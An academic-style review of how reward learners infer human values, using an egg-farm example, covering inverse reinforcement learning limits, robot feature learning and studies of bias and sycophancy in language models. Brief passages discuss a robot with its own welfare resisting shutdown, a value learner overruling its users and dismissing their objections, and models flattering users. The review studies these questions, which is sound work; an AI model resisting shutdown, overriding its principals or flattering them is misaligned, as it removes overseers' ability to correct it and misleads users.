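Tse and colleagues ask for a basic level of concern, on the principle that we should prevent harm to animals when doing so does not involve significant costs. This avoids the hardest comparison, how many hens equal a person, but the result depends heavily on what counts as "significant". The aviary cuts the egg company's profit from 6 to 4, and if losing a third of the profit is a significant cost, the basic standard allows the cages.

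Coghlan and Parker argued in a commentary on the proposal for stronger alignment with animal welfare in some uses of AI. In the abstract of their 2026 reply on PhilPeople, Tse and colleagues agree that the right degree of alignment depends on the application. They had settled for "basic" alignment with language models for practical reasons, not because they thought animals were owed no more. They now accept what they call an incrementalist requirement, to go beyond the basic level as that becomes feasible and desirable. This seems sensible, since software that sets the lighting, feed and crowding in a barn affects hens far more than a chatbot that suggests omelette recipes.

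### When the learner itself might matter

A basic standard is harder to define for digital minds, because making an AI safe may itself harm it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. The company adjusts her by trial and error over the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, much of it resembling dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think coherently, it secretly tests her in virtual situations. Its safety methods include confining her, watching her and changing her goals.

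Most people would call this treatment monstrous if Emma were human, yet confinement, surveillance and goal modification are standard ways of making AI safe. Bradley and Saad set out ten such ethical challenges, drawing on ordinary judgments about wrongs such as deception, wrongful destruction and inflicting suffering. They argue that the challenges also apply to advanced successors of today's language models if those merit moral consideration, which by their definition requires only a non-negligible probability of being a moral patient. They conclude that a strong presumption exists against creating and aligning systems like Emma, and that developers should wait until they have resolved these problems. They don't conclude that ethical alignment is impossible or that anyone should release unaligned systems.

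*Futures with Digital Minds* reports the view that AI safety and AI welfare are likely to conflict, but also a proposal to pursue welfare through safety. Under this proposal, giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue would make them both less dangerous to people and better off. People would have a selfish reason to grant these rights, which matters given how humans have treated other beings when respecting their welfare required sacrifice. The worry about blame applies directly here because these are legal rights, not just a term in a sum.

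Russell's approach leaves out the robot's own welfare because he assumes that the robot, unlike a human employee, "has no interests of its own". One of the approach's main safety results is that a robot unsure of what people want has no incentive to stop them from switching it off. That result might no longer hold if designers added the robot's welfare to its objective, because a robot that would be worse off if switched off would have a reason to resist.

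## Does accurate inference copy the demonstrators' moral blind spots?

Accurate inference does copy the demonstrators' moral blind spots. If the egg company's managers give hen suffering no weight, a learner that infers their values correctly will give it none either, even if it has a feature for suffering. This is harder to notice than a missing feature. If the managers cared about hens and the learner couldn't represent that, it might mispredict some of their choices, which could lead someone to investigate. A learner that has correctly inferred their indifference can predict their choices perfectly, so there may be no errors to prompt an investigation.

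Most people say they oppose cruelty, but many buy eggs from caged hens. What a learner should conclude about these people depends on why they buy the eggs.

### Why did he buy the cages?

Suppose a manager keeps buying cages for hens. He may not care about the hens, or he may believe that they don't mind cages. His bank may refuse to lend him the money for anything else, or he may intend to buy aviaries but give in whenever he sees the price. If he doesn't care about the hens, a machine that bought aviaries on his behalf would only annoy him, but in the other three cases it would be doing what he wanted.

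Further observation can separate some of these explanations. Someone could show him round a barn, or arrange the loan, and see whether his orders change. Weakness of will is harder to detect. Let w be the weight he gives to suffering, relative to a weight of 1 on profit, and let k be the share of that concern that survives until he signs the order. He then chooses as if the weight were kw. In the original comparison the aviary earns 2 less than the cages and spares the hens 4 units of suffering, so under the Boltzmann rule, with a β of 1, the logarithm of the odds that he picks it is

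−2 + 4kw.

If he picks the aviary 27% of the time, this comes to −1, and kw is 0.25. He might care a little and act on all of it (w = 0.25, k = 1), or care four times as much and act on a quarter of it (w = 1, k = 0.25). As long as k stays the same, observing his choices with new barns and new prices won't separate k from w, because they always appear multiplied together. If kw is zero, he may not care about hens at all, or he may care a lot and never act on it.

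Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who reflexively hits back when someone attacks him. Whether hitting back reveals anything about his values depends on what happened in his mind beforehand, which a learner never observes.

### Any values fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this difficulty is completely general. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which assigns every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes the learner knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so it could learn nothing from more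 observation.

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour is therefore consistent with every reward function. The learner also has no safe policy to fall back on, because every policy will, under some reward function, fall short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

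A planner that ignores its owner's values is a silly explanation, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any explanation of a manager's behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. These explanations need only a few extra lines:

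- He has no values, and buys what he buys regardless.
- He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever he in fact does and 0 for everything else.
- He always takes the action he likes least, and he hates whatever he in fact does.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't even establish whether the manager wants to spare the hens or hurt them. If the true explanation is that he tries to spare them, reversing both his goal and the way he pursues it gives a manager who wants to hurt them and gets every decision wrong. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the program for the second is barely longer.

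These results hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, though one could devise a language in which they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the silly ones. Part of their argument is that a reasonable explanation has to include how strong each bias is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

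In physics, this kind of tie would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but anyone can use either. Two accounts of a manager can also agree on every order he will ever place, but a machine acting for him still has to choose between them, because it would buy aviaries under one and cages under the other.

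Inferring values is still possible. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The Boltzmann rule is one of them. It fixes the planner in advance, which in the farm example means setting k to 1. Choosing a different planner means deciding which of a person's habits are mistakes. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* treats the same decision as an ethical one when developers try to remove human biases from language models.

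Observing how someone reasons may reveal what they value when their behavior alone cannot. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she matches his bet. She may want the money and have inferred that he probably doesn't hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he does hold them. These two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer who saw which calculation she made could tell which one she had, provided they knew what each step in her brain represented.

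### A principle the managers break

Suppose that all the managers say they hold the principle "do not cause needless pain", and that they buy the aviary 27% of the time. The aviary is the better plan for anyone whose weight on suffering is above 0.5. Here is what a learner would infer by different methods, with invented observations:

| Method | Observation | Inferred weight | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
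| Conduct at face value | Managers buy the aviary 27% of the time | 0.25 | Cages |
| Considered judgment | On reflection, 88% of answers favour the aviary | 1 | Aviary |
| Principle against conduct | Managers call this pain needless, but cause it | Above 0.5 | Aviary |
| Principle against conduct | Managers call this pain necessary | 0.25 | Cages |
| Wider pool | Half the pool are newcomers with a weight of 1 | 0.63 | Aviary |
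| Wider pool | A quarter of the pool are newcomers with a weight of 1 | 0.44 | Cages |
| Extrapolation | After a week in the barns, managers would choose the aviary 95% of the time | 1.24 | Aviary |
| Extrapolation | After ten years in the barns, managers would choose it 20% of the time | 0.15 | Cages |

A system that takes the managers' conduct at face value and maximises the reward it infers does worse than one that copies their conduct. The managers buy an aviary in more than a quarter of cases, but the reward-maximising system never buys one.

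### Asking people to think it over

The company could describe both barns to the managers when they aren't placing orders, and ask which one it would be right to buy. This assumes that their answers express their values better than their purchases do. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions. A manager may also say what he thinks the interviewer wants to hear.

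The farmer may not have a settled answer to give, either. He says he wants profit from the barns, and when asked whether he is sure, he says yes. A learner that assumes he knows his own values will then maximise profit. But he may have only a set of rough ideas about what he wants, each reliable in familiar situations. In that case the learner should ask about situations where profit comes without the things that usually accompany it. It could ask whether he would still want the profit if his neighbours despised him for how he made it, or if he could no longer bear to walk through the barns. His answers may be inconsistent, but the learner will have found that out before acting.

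Stuart Armstrong has proposed a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a single utility function. The AI would do most of the inferring, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people would still have to supply the assumptions, the definitions and the procedure for combining preferences. If a designer left animals out of the definitions, the function would leave them out too, however carefully the AI synthesised it.

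### When principles and conduct conflict

A learner could instead treat the conflict between what people say and what they do as evidence. If a manager sincerely calls the pain in the cages needless, he must think that sparing 4 units of suffering is worth more than 2 units of profit, so w is above 0.5. His purchases show that kw is 0.25, so he acts on less than half of his concern. This gives only a lower limit on w, and it depends heavily on the word "needless", because a manager who thinks cheap eggs justify the cages has broken no principle. The learner could also conclude that the manager doesn't really hold the principle he states.

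Votes and egg sales in California show how hard such a gap is to interpret. In 2018, about 62% of voters backed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. That year, only about 15% of the eggs sold in the state were cage-free, according to *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025). Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen on average.

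Vukina and colleagues explain how someone with consistent values, and no weakness of will, can buy caged eggs and vote to ban them. In their model, a person feels some distress, worth λ dollars, over every dozen eggs from caged hens, whoever buys it. Suppose λ is one cent for a particular shopper, and 10,000 other people each buy a dozen caged eggs. Switching to cage-free costs her $1.37 and spares her one cent's worth of distress, while a ban costs her the same amount and spares her about $100 worth. So she buys caged eggs but votes to ban them. Her purchases alone are compatible with a λ of zero, and adding her vote shows only that λ is between about a hundredth of a cent and $1.37.

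The model fits some of the data. Across 18,837 voting precincts, the gap between votes and purchases tended to be wider where the price premium for cage-free eggs was higher. It tended to be narrower where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties, which Vukina and colleagues used as a sign of indifference to animal welfare. The model also predicts a wider gap when a vote binds more people, but a single statewide vote couldn't test that.

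*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) had people buy snacks with real money and then vote on banning snacks made with caged eggs. In the control condition, about 80% of those who had chosen such a snack voted for the ban. If this gap arose because a single vote rarely decides the result, it should have been larger in larger groups. People voted in groups of roughly five or fifty, and the gap was larger in the small groups. Fifty people are still very few compared with a state, so the experiment weakens that explanation without refuting it. Ignorance accounted for some of the gap, but even with clear labels, support for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the market share of cage-free snacks. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk says the remaining explanation is that people have different preferences as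 shoppers and as voters. If so, there is no single true weight behind both choices for a reward learner to find.

### Asking other people

If the managers share a blind spot, the company could add demonstrators who don't. If the managers' weight is 0.25, the newcomers' weight is 1 and the learner averages everyone's weights, newcomers must make up more than a third of the pool for the learner to favour the aviary. This works only if people without the blind spot are available and the designer can recognise them. If almost everyone in a society accepts cages, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that acceptance.

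Children are one group who might differ. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) uses comparison data in which American children aged five to nine favoured people over dogs and pigs much less than adults did when choosing which of two sinking boats to save. But few people would let five-year-olds set farm policy, and a designer who recruits children because they care about animals has already decided what the answer should be. People in a more varied pool also disagree more about what behaviour means. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways.

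*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* objects to averaging and vote-counting in general, because people learn what matters to them as they meet new situations, and a fixed tally would stop that learning. An example would be a tally of managers' views taken before any of them had seen an aviary.

### Predicting what people would want

Extrapolation is meant to include that learning in advance by predicting what people would want if they were better informed. Yudkowsky's proposal is an extreme version of it. Extrapolation works best when the blind spot comes from ignorance. A manager who wrongly believes that hens don't mind cages would presumably change his orders if he knew better, but more information wouldn't change the orders of a manager who already knows and doesn't care.

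Nobody can observe the better-informed manager, so the learner has to simulate him, and the result depends on how he becomes informed. Either a week or ten years in the barns would give him more information, but the week might shock him and the ten years might harden him. Philosophers have long suggested reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises principles and particular judgments until they fit together, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that such proposals all remain underdefined and disputed.

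Extending a moral idea to new cases raises a similar question. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses how an AI might sensibly extend a concept it has learned, such as when deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. "Needless pain" plainly covers kicking a hen, but thoughtful people could disagree about whether it covers breeding hens to lay more eggs when this makes their bones break more easily.

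Any method that infers that people's values are better than their actions also gives a machine a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. If the company's system estimates that the managers' weight is 1 and that they act on a quarter of it, it will buy aviaries over their protests. This is good for the hens if the system is right about k, but if it is wrong, the managers can't correct it by objecting, because it will attribute their objections to weakness of will.

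### Do language models inherit people's biases?

Developers train chatbots on human writing and then often on human ratings of their answers. If learning from people passes on their blind spots, those blind spots should appear in chatbots.

Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 models from six companies and laboratories 1,003 statements that treat harm to animals as unremarkable, such as praise for a new pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. So the models could represent the consideration but mostly gave it little weight, as one would expect if they had learned from people who do the same. They also followed Western custom by condemning the use of animals for fur more often (49% of cases) than for meat (28%). More capable models did not reliably condemn more of the statements.

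The attitudes that models inherit differ somewhat from people's. On a standard questionnaire about attitudes to animals, most models scored as less speciesist than the average American. But in the sinking-boat dilemmas they favoured humans more strongly than adults do, nearly always saving one person over as many as 100 animals.

Judgments about people provide more direct evidence of amplification. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with human participants on realistic dilemmas. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing, and the models did so more strongly. Some moral philosophers would defend that distinction. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so that rewording it reversed their advice, which is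 harder to defend. A comparison of models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots suggested that the fine-tuning was responsible. However, the models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

Human ratings can also reward people's bias in their own favor. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models' answers cleared the writer of blame in 51% of cases. They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel with either a flattering model or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering model felt more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends, but they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. A reward learner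 that predicts such ratings accurately will learn to flatter. The experiment shows this incentive, but it did not measure how the ratings affect training, so it does not prove that the incentive produced the 51% rate.

Sometimes the learner adds a bias that its raters did not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined preference models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. On average, features such as length and jargon correlated positively with the trained models' preferences (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). This bias is an inference error, so more accurate inference would fix it.

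There are reasons to be careful with all of these figures. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, shifted models' judgments by more than 30% with emotional pictures and stories unrelated to the case. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models draw on different moral concerns from a representative sample of people, and that the difference grows with capability. If this is right, the human biases in today's models may be a poor guide to those in later ones. But *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*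 (2026) reports that changing only gender and pronouns altered judgments of fairness in six model families, all of which shared some biases, which suggests a common source such as human text.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows how amplification can happen, in an experiment about emotions rather than morals. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. When the researchers trained the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time, because the most common label is always the best guess when the labels are unrelated to the faces. When they used accurate labels with the same slight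 tilt, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. Similarly, the egg company's system turns 73% cages into 100% cages because it always acts on the stronger preference.

Glickman and Sharot then had new participants make the same judgments alongside the biased network. Before they saw its answers, these participants judged 50% of the groups to be more sad. By the last round they judged 61% of the groups to be more sad, even though they answered for each group before seeing the network's answer. If moral judgments respond the same way, which the experiment did not test, managers who work with a system that always recommends cages will start to choose cages more often. If a company then retrains the system on those choices, the new training data will show less concern for hens than the original data did.

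## Can a learner notice that a feature is missing, and be taught it?

A learner can sometimes notice that a feature is missing. If people keep giving up things that its reward functions can represent to get something they can't, their behaviour looks wasteful under all of those functions, and the learner can measure that waste. Someone can then teach it the missing feature, provided that the recorded state reflects it. None of this helps if the people it learns from don't care about that feature.

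Roboticists developed the first methods between 2018 and 2022, mostly using robot arms that carry cups of coffee. In 2026, researchers looked for features that teachers had neglected and for information that never reached the data.

### Measuring how badly every reward fits

Most learners use a fixed value for β, which measures how consistently people choose in the Boltzmann rule. In 2020 Bobu and colleagues proposed inferring it together with the reward weights. If the robot can represent the person's real reward, some set of weights should explain her behaviour with a fairly high β. Otherwise, she looks erratic whatever weights the robot tries, and only a low β fits.

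In their set-up a person guides a robot arm through a complete movement, ξ. The robot adds up its features along the movement to get Φ(ξ) and treats them as costs with weights θ, so that

P(ξ | θ, β) = e^(−β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ e^(−β θ·Φ(ξ′)).

The sum runs over movements the person could have made, which the researchers approximated with 1,500 samples. Bayes' rule then updates θ and β together. Because doubling θ has the same effect as doubling β, the researchers fix the length of θ at one. The robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ.

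The designer decides what the robot does after a flag, such as stopping to ask or discarding the demonstration. Even without a flag, a demonstration that nothing explains does little harm, because when β is 0, every θ predicts it equally well and the robot's beliefs about θ do not change.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a kitchen task in which a robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for movement speed, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm.

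When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. Pooling all 12 also gave the right weights, but β peaked at about 1 instead of 100 because two people had strayed too close to the laptop. The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature. The probability spread over all 19 combinations at the lowest values of β, and pooling the demonstrations lowered β further.

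Two other tests went less well. From a different starting position, some people who steered the cup away from their bodies happened to steer it around the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. In the other test, the robot had the right feature, closeness to the table, but people found it hard to demonstrate. The best movement under the robot's formula drops the cup to table height at once, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration left the robot's estimate of what they wanted uncertain, though all 12 together gave the right answer.

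### Ignoring a push that makes no sense

An earlier version of the method, which Bobu and colleagues published in 2018, works on brief pushes while the robot is moving. Someone who wants the arm nearer the table should push it straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm ends up slightly nearer the table, most of her effort was wasted as far as the table is concerned, so she probably wanted something else. The robot finds the smallest push u\* that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with her actual push u:

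β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If her push has a squared size of 5 and the most efficient push has a squared size of 4, β̂ is 3.5. If the most efficient push has a squared size of 1 instead, β̂ is about 0.9.

The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, and the lower that probability, the less it updates its weights. To calibrate this conversion, the researchers told 12 people what to correct, collected their pushes, and then recalculated β̂ as if the robot lacked the relevant feature. The calibration therefore depends on experimenters knowing which feature is missing, and a designer can only hope that pushes about a feature nobody has thought of will resemble the ones collected.

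In a second experiment, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in two of the four tasks and lacked it in the other two. Everyone used both an ordinary learner and the new one, without knowing how either worked. When the feature was missing, the new learner's movements were significantly closer to the desired movement than the ordinary learner's (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, there was no detectable difference.

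Participants reported less unintended learning from the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding them. That makes sense, because the robot still hadn't learned what they were trying to teach it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method only reduces learning, and that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature as well.

### Teaching the missing feature

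In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person for feature traces when β is low, meaning that it can't explain a correction. To give a trace, she places the arm where the missing quantity is strong and moves it steadily to where the quantity is weak. For the laptop, she would start directly above it and move outwards until she was comfortable with the distance.

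She never has to put a number on anything. The robot assumes only that each point on a trace has more of the feature than every later point, apart from occasional slips. A trace of 39 points, the average length in their experiments, contains 741 such comparisons. A small neural network φ takes in the raw state and returns a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it until

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

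matches the comparisons as well as possible. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to a feature instead of a reward. Training also pushes all the starting points towards one common value and all the end points towards another.

The robot then adds φ to its list with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the earlier correction that it couldn't explain. So it learns what the quantity is from the traces and how much it matters from the correction.

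The researchers compared this with deep IRL, which trains a neural network to find a reward from complete demonstrations. In three tasks with up to ten traces or demonstrations, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward than deep IRL's were at every amount of data. Extra demonstrations did not steadily improve deep IRL.

Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 newcomers to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each feature. The errors in the newcomers' features were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on these features still beat deep IRL, even though deep IRL had an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. However, all 12 newcomers had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The researchers say it remains to be tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly.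 They also doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, extended the method to robots that start with no features at all. The extended method beat deep IRL most of the time, though the results were less clear when novices taught the features. They also point out that the choice of features limits what a robot can learn, even if a neural network combines them. One way around this is to drop the list of features and train a neural reward directly on the state, as Mehta and Losey (2022) do in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

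Either way, the state has to contain the missing quantity in some form. The robot could learn about the laptop because its raw state included the laptop's position. Even then, training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult, because irrelevant numbers happened to vary along with the relevant ones. The researchers therefore trained each feature on only positions or only orientations, which required knowing which of the two the feature depended on.

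A welfare inspector could give a trace for hens by ordering barn recordings from the most distressed flock to the calmest. A network might learn to recognise distress from the sounds and movements, or it might learn that the calm barns had dimmer lights.

### Features that the teacher neglected

A robot can have the right feature and still learn nothing about it because its teacher was busy with something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own β:

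P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ e^(Σ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(ξ)).

The weight θᵢ measures how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ measures how much attention she paid to it while demonstrating. The demonstrations reveal only the product of the two, just as a manager's actions reveal only the product of his concern for hens and the share of that concern he acts on.

Their method detects neglected features by how much each feature varies across demonstrations. People who attend to the distance from a laptop keep it roughly the same each time, while people who aren't thinking about it let it vary. The researchers simulate both kinds of teacher to learn how much variation to expect from each, and the robot uses this to infer which set of features the real teacher most probably neglected. It then tells the teacher, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

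In simulations this recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. The results with people were mixed. Twelve participants taught a real robot arm, and the researchers always named the neglected feature correctly, so the study did not test whether the robot could detect it. Normalised reward rose by 0.021 when the feature was named, but fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it showed participants its current behaviour first. The gain depended on telling the learner which features each demonstration was about. Without that information, reward fell by 0.017 even when the feature was named, and when every condition got the same weighting the differences were no longer significant. Participants did not find teaching easier with the feature named, or clearly prefer that method.

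*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with questions that ask a person to choose between two movements. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and starts the weights of features it classifies as irrelevant near zero. It then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should teach it most, and these usually differ in the neglected features. Across 20 simulated settings, this method beat standard preference learning by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, both the revised starting beliefs and a note naming the feature to attend to significantly improved the learned reward.

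In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward learned with the note improved at first and then got worse, because people who attended only to that feature gave no information about how to trade it off against the others. On the egg farm, a manager told to attend only to suffering will pick the kinder barn every time, and his answers won't show how many eggs he would give up for it.

Both methods find neglected features only on a list that somebody has already written. A language model first removes the features that it predicts a typical person would consider unnecessary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* instructed the model to remove any feature whose relevance was unclear. If the model removed hen suffering, the second method would start the weight on hen suffering near zero. Evidence could still change that weight, but the robot would choose its questions to learn about other features.

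Looking for variation can also miss neglect. If the managers have only ever bought cages, every order has involved the same level of suffering. The method treats low variation as a sign of attention, so it would probably classify suffering as something they had considered.

### Measuring what the records leave out

Sound decisions can look like mistakes when the data omit the information behind them. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are nearly always right, and ask how much missing information would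 be needed to make their decisions look optimal.

The method first learns one reward function for all patients from the recorded data. It then freezes that function and fits a separate set of adjustments to the reward for each patient's record, with a penalty on their size. The adjustments can only explain what the shared function could not, and one adjustment can account for several decisions about the same patient. The average size of the adjustments measures how much unrecorded information the behaviour may reflect.

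In a simulated navigation task, a hidden fact determined whether the expert turned left or right. Ordinary IRL predicted 67.9% of the actions around the turn, while the adjusted version predicted 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2. In a version with two turns, the adjustment was 1.1 when one hidden fact governed both and 2.7 when two separate facts governed them. In a cancer simulator, the adjustment was 0.54 when the data lacked one minor measurement and 1.65 when the data recorded only the time.

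They also studied how intensive-care doctors treated low blood pressure. With only the time recorded, the average adjustment was 13.66, and adding measurements that barely predicted treatment only reduced it to 13.56. With all 14 clinical measurements, it fell to 5.63, and the adjustments raised the share of actions predicted from 63% to 89%. The doctors may have been responding to something they saw at the bedside. But some of the improvement in prediction was bound to happen, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to that patient's own treatment. If some doctors were simply inconsistent, the method would treat their inconsistency as missing information.

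Unlike the two methods from Merker and colleagues, this one can detect something that nobody has listed. It shows roughly where the missing information matters and how much, but not what it is. The managers' ventilation decision depended on how the hens were doing, which the records didn't show. If they made this decision every month, the adjustments would differ between aviaries, and the company could investigate why. The choice between cages and aviaries would not show up in the adjustments, because the records already show the type of barn and a sufficiently flexible shared reward can favour aviaries without any adjustment.

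### Who has to care, and what they have to give up

Suppose the egg company's system infers β, and its designers assume that nobody dislikes eggs or enjoys spending money. This assumption rules out negative weights, which Bobu and colleagues also excluded from their kitchen experiment for practical reasons. Every allowed set of weights then favours cages. If managers who care about hens buy the aviary 18 times out of 20, a β near zero explains their purchases at least 33,000 times better than a β of 1, whichever allowed weights are used, so the system flags a problem.

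Now suppose that the system learns from a pool of raters, some of whom care about hens as much as the suffering function says and some of whom care only about profit. With equal weights on output and cost, the best-fitting β depends on the mix:

| Raters who care | Choices that favour the aviary | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 0 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| A quarter | 31% | 0.57 |
| A tenth | 20% | 1.00 |
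| None | 12% | 1.41 |

The fit looks best when no rater cares about the missing feature. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would raise no flag until about 28% of the raters cared, and would treat the concern of a smaller share as noise. Calculating β separately for each rater would help, because those who cared would stand out with a β of 0, however few they were.

A low β flags a problem but, as Bobu and colleagues note, doesn't show whether a feature is missing or the behavioural model is wrong. Managers who mistakenly believed that aviaries were cheaper to run would produce the same flag as managers who cared about hens. Asking the managers to teach the missing feature might distinguish the two groups, since the first would have nothing to teach.

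The flag also depends on the class being narrow. If the designers allow negative weights, a dislike of eggs and a taste for spending again explain the caring managers' purchases exactly, with a β of 1.41, the same value indifferent managers get in the table. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. The more functions a class contains, the more likely one of them is to explain the input, and the harder it is to see that the right one is missing.

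Their remedy is more data and more varied data, which can work in the farm example. Suppose the managers also choose between barns that differ only in cost and between barns that differ only in output, by 2 units in each case. They pick the cheaper or more productive barn 88% of the time, so they evidently don't enjoy spending or dislike eggs. If all three kinds of choice are equally common, no weights on output and cost fit all three, and the best β falls from 1.41 to 0.37.

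Variety helps only if people give up something that the system counts in order to be kind. When two aviaries have equal output and cost, every value of β predicts an even split, so the estimate of β doesn't change even if the managers pick the kinder one 20 times in a row. An engineer who compared the predictions with the purchases would notice the pattern if she could tell which aviary was kinder. If the kinder aviary cost slightly more, the managers' choices would look wasteful, and the estimate of β would fall unless the system could again attribute them to a taste for spending.

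If all the raters are indifferent to the missing feature, even varied choices won't reveal it, and the company would have to ask someone else, such as a welfare inspector.

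## Do neural reward models and language models supply the missing features?

Neural reward models and language models mostly do supply the missing features, at least for considerations that people write about, but a learner can have a feature and give it no weight. A robot that lacked a feature for the laptop needed a person to trace it by hand. A large language model is trained on veterinary papers, campaign leaflets and farming manuals, so if the egg company builds its reward learner on one, the learner can represent hen suffering from the start, without anyone having to think of it or define it.

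For the hens to benefit, the network must represent their suffering, meaning that some quantity inside it rises and falls with how much they suffer. The reward must also give that quantity weight, and the weight must persist when the wording or task changes and when the company trains the model further on something else.

### Is the feature there?

There is good evidence that language models represent the missing features. The models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested recognised most speciesist statements but condemned far fewer, which the researchers call an "evaluative rather than epistemic" problem. A few models missed many of the statements. o3-mini recognised only 47% of them, while GPT-4o recognised 98%.

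An early experiment shows how loosely weight is tied to representation. Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, had ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.1 answer questions about 17 kinds of animal from several moral perspectives. ChatGPT 4 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for its consideration of the animal's own point of view. These are some of the average scores:

| Animal | Animals as tools for people | Public opinion | Kantian ethics |
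|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 51 | 92 | 97 |
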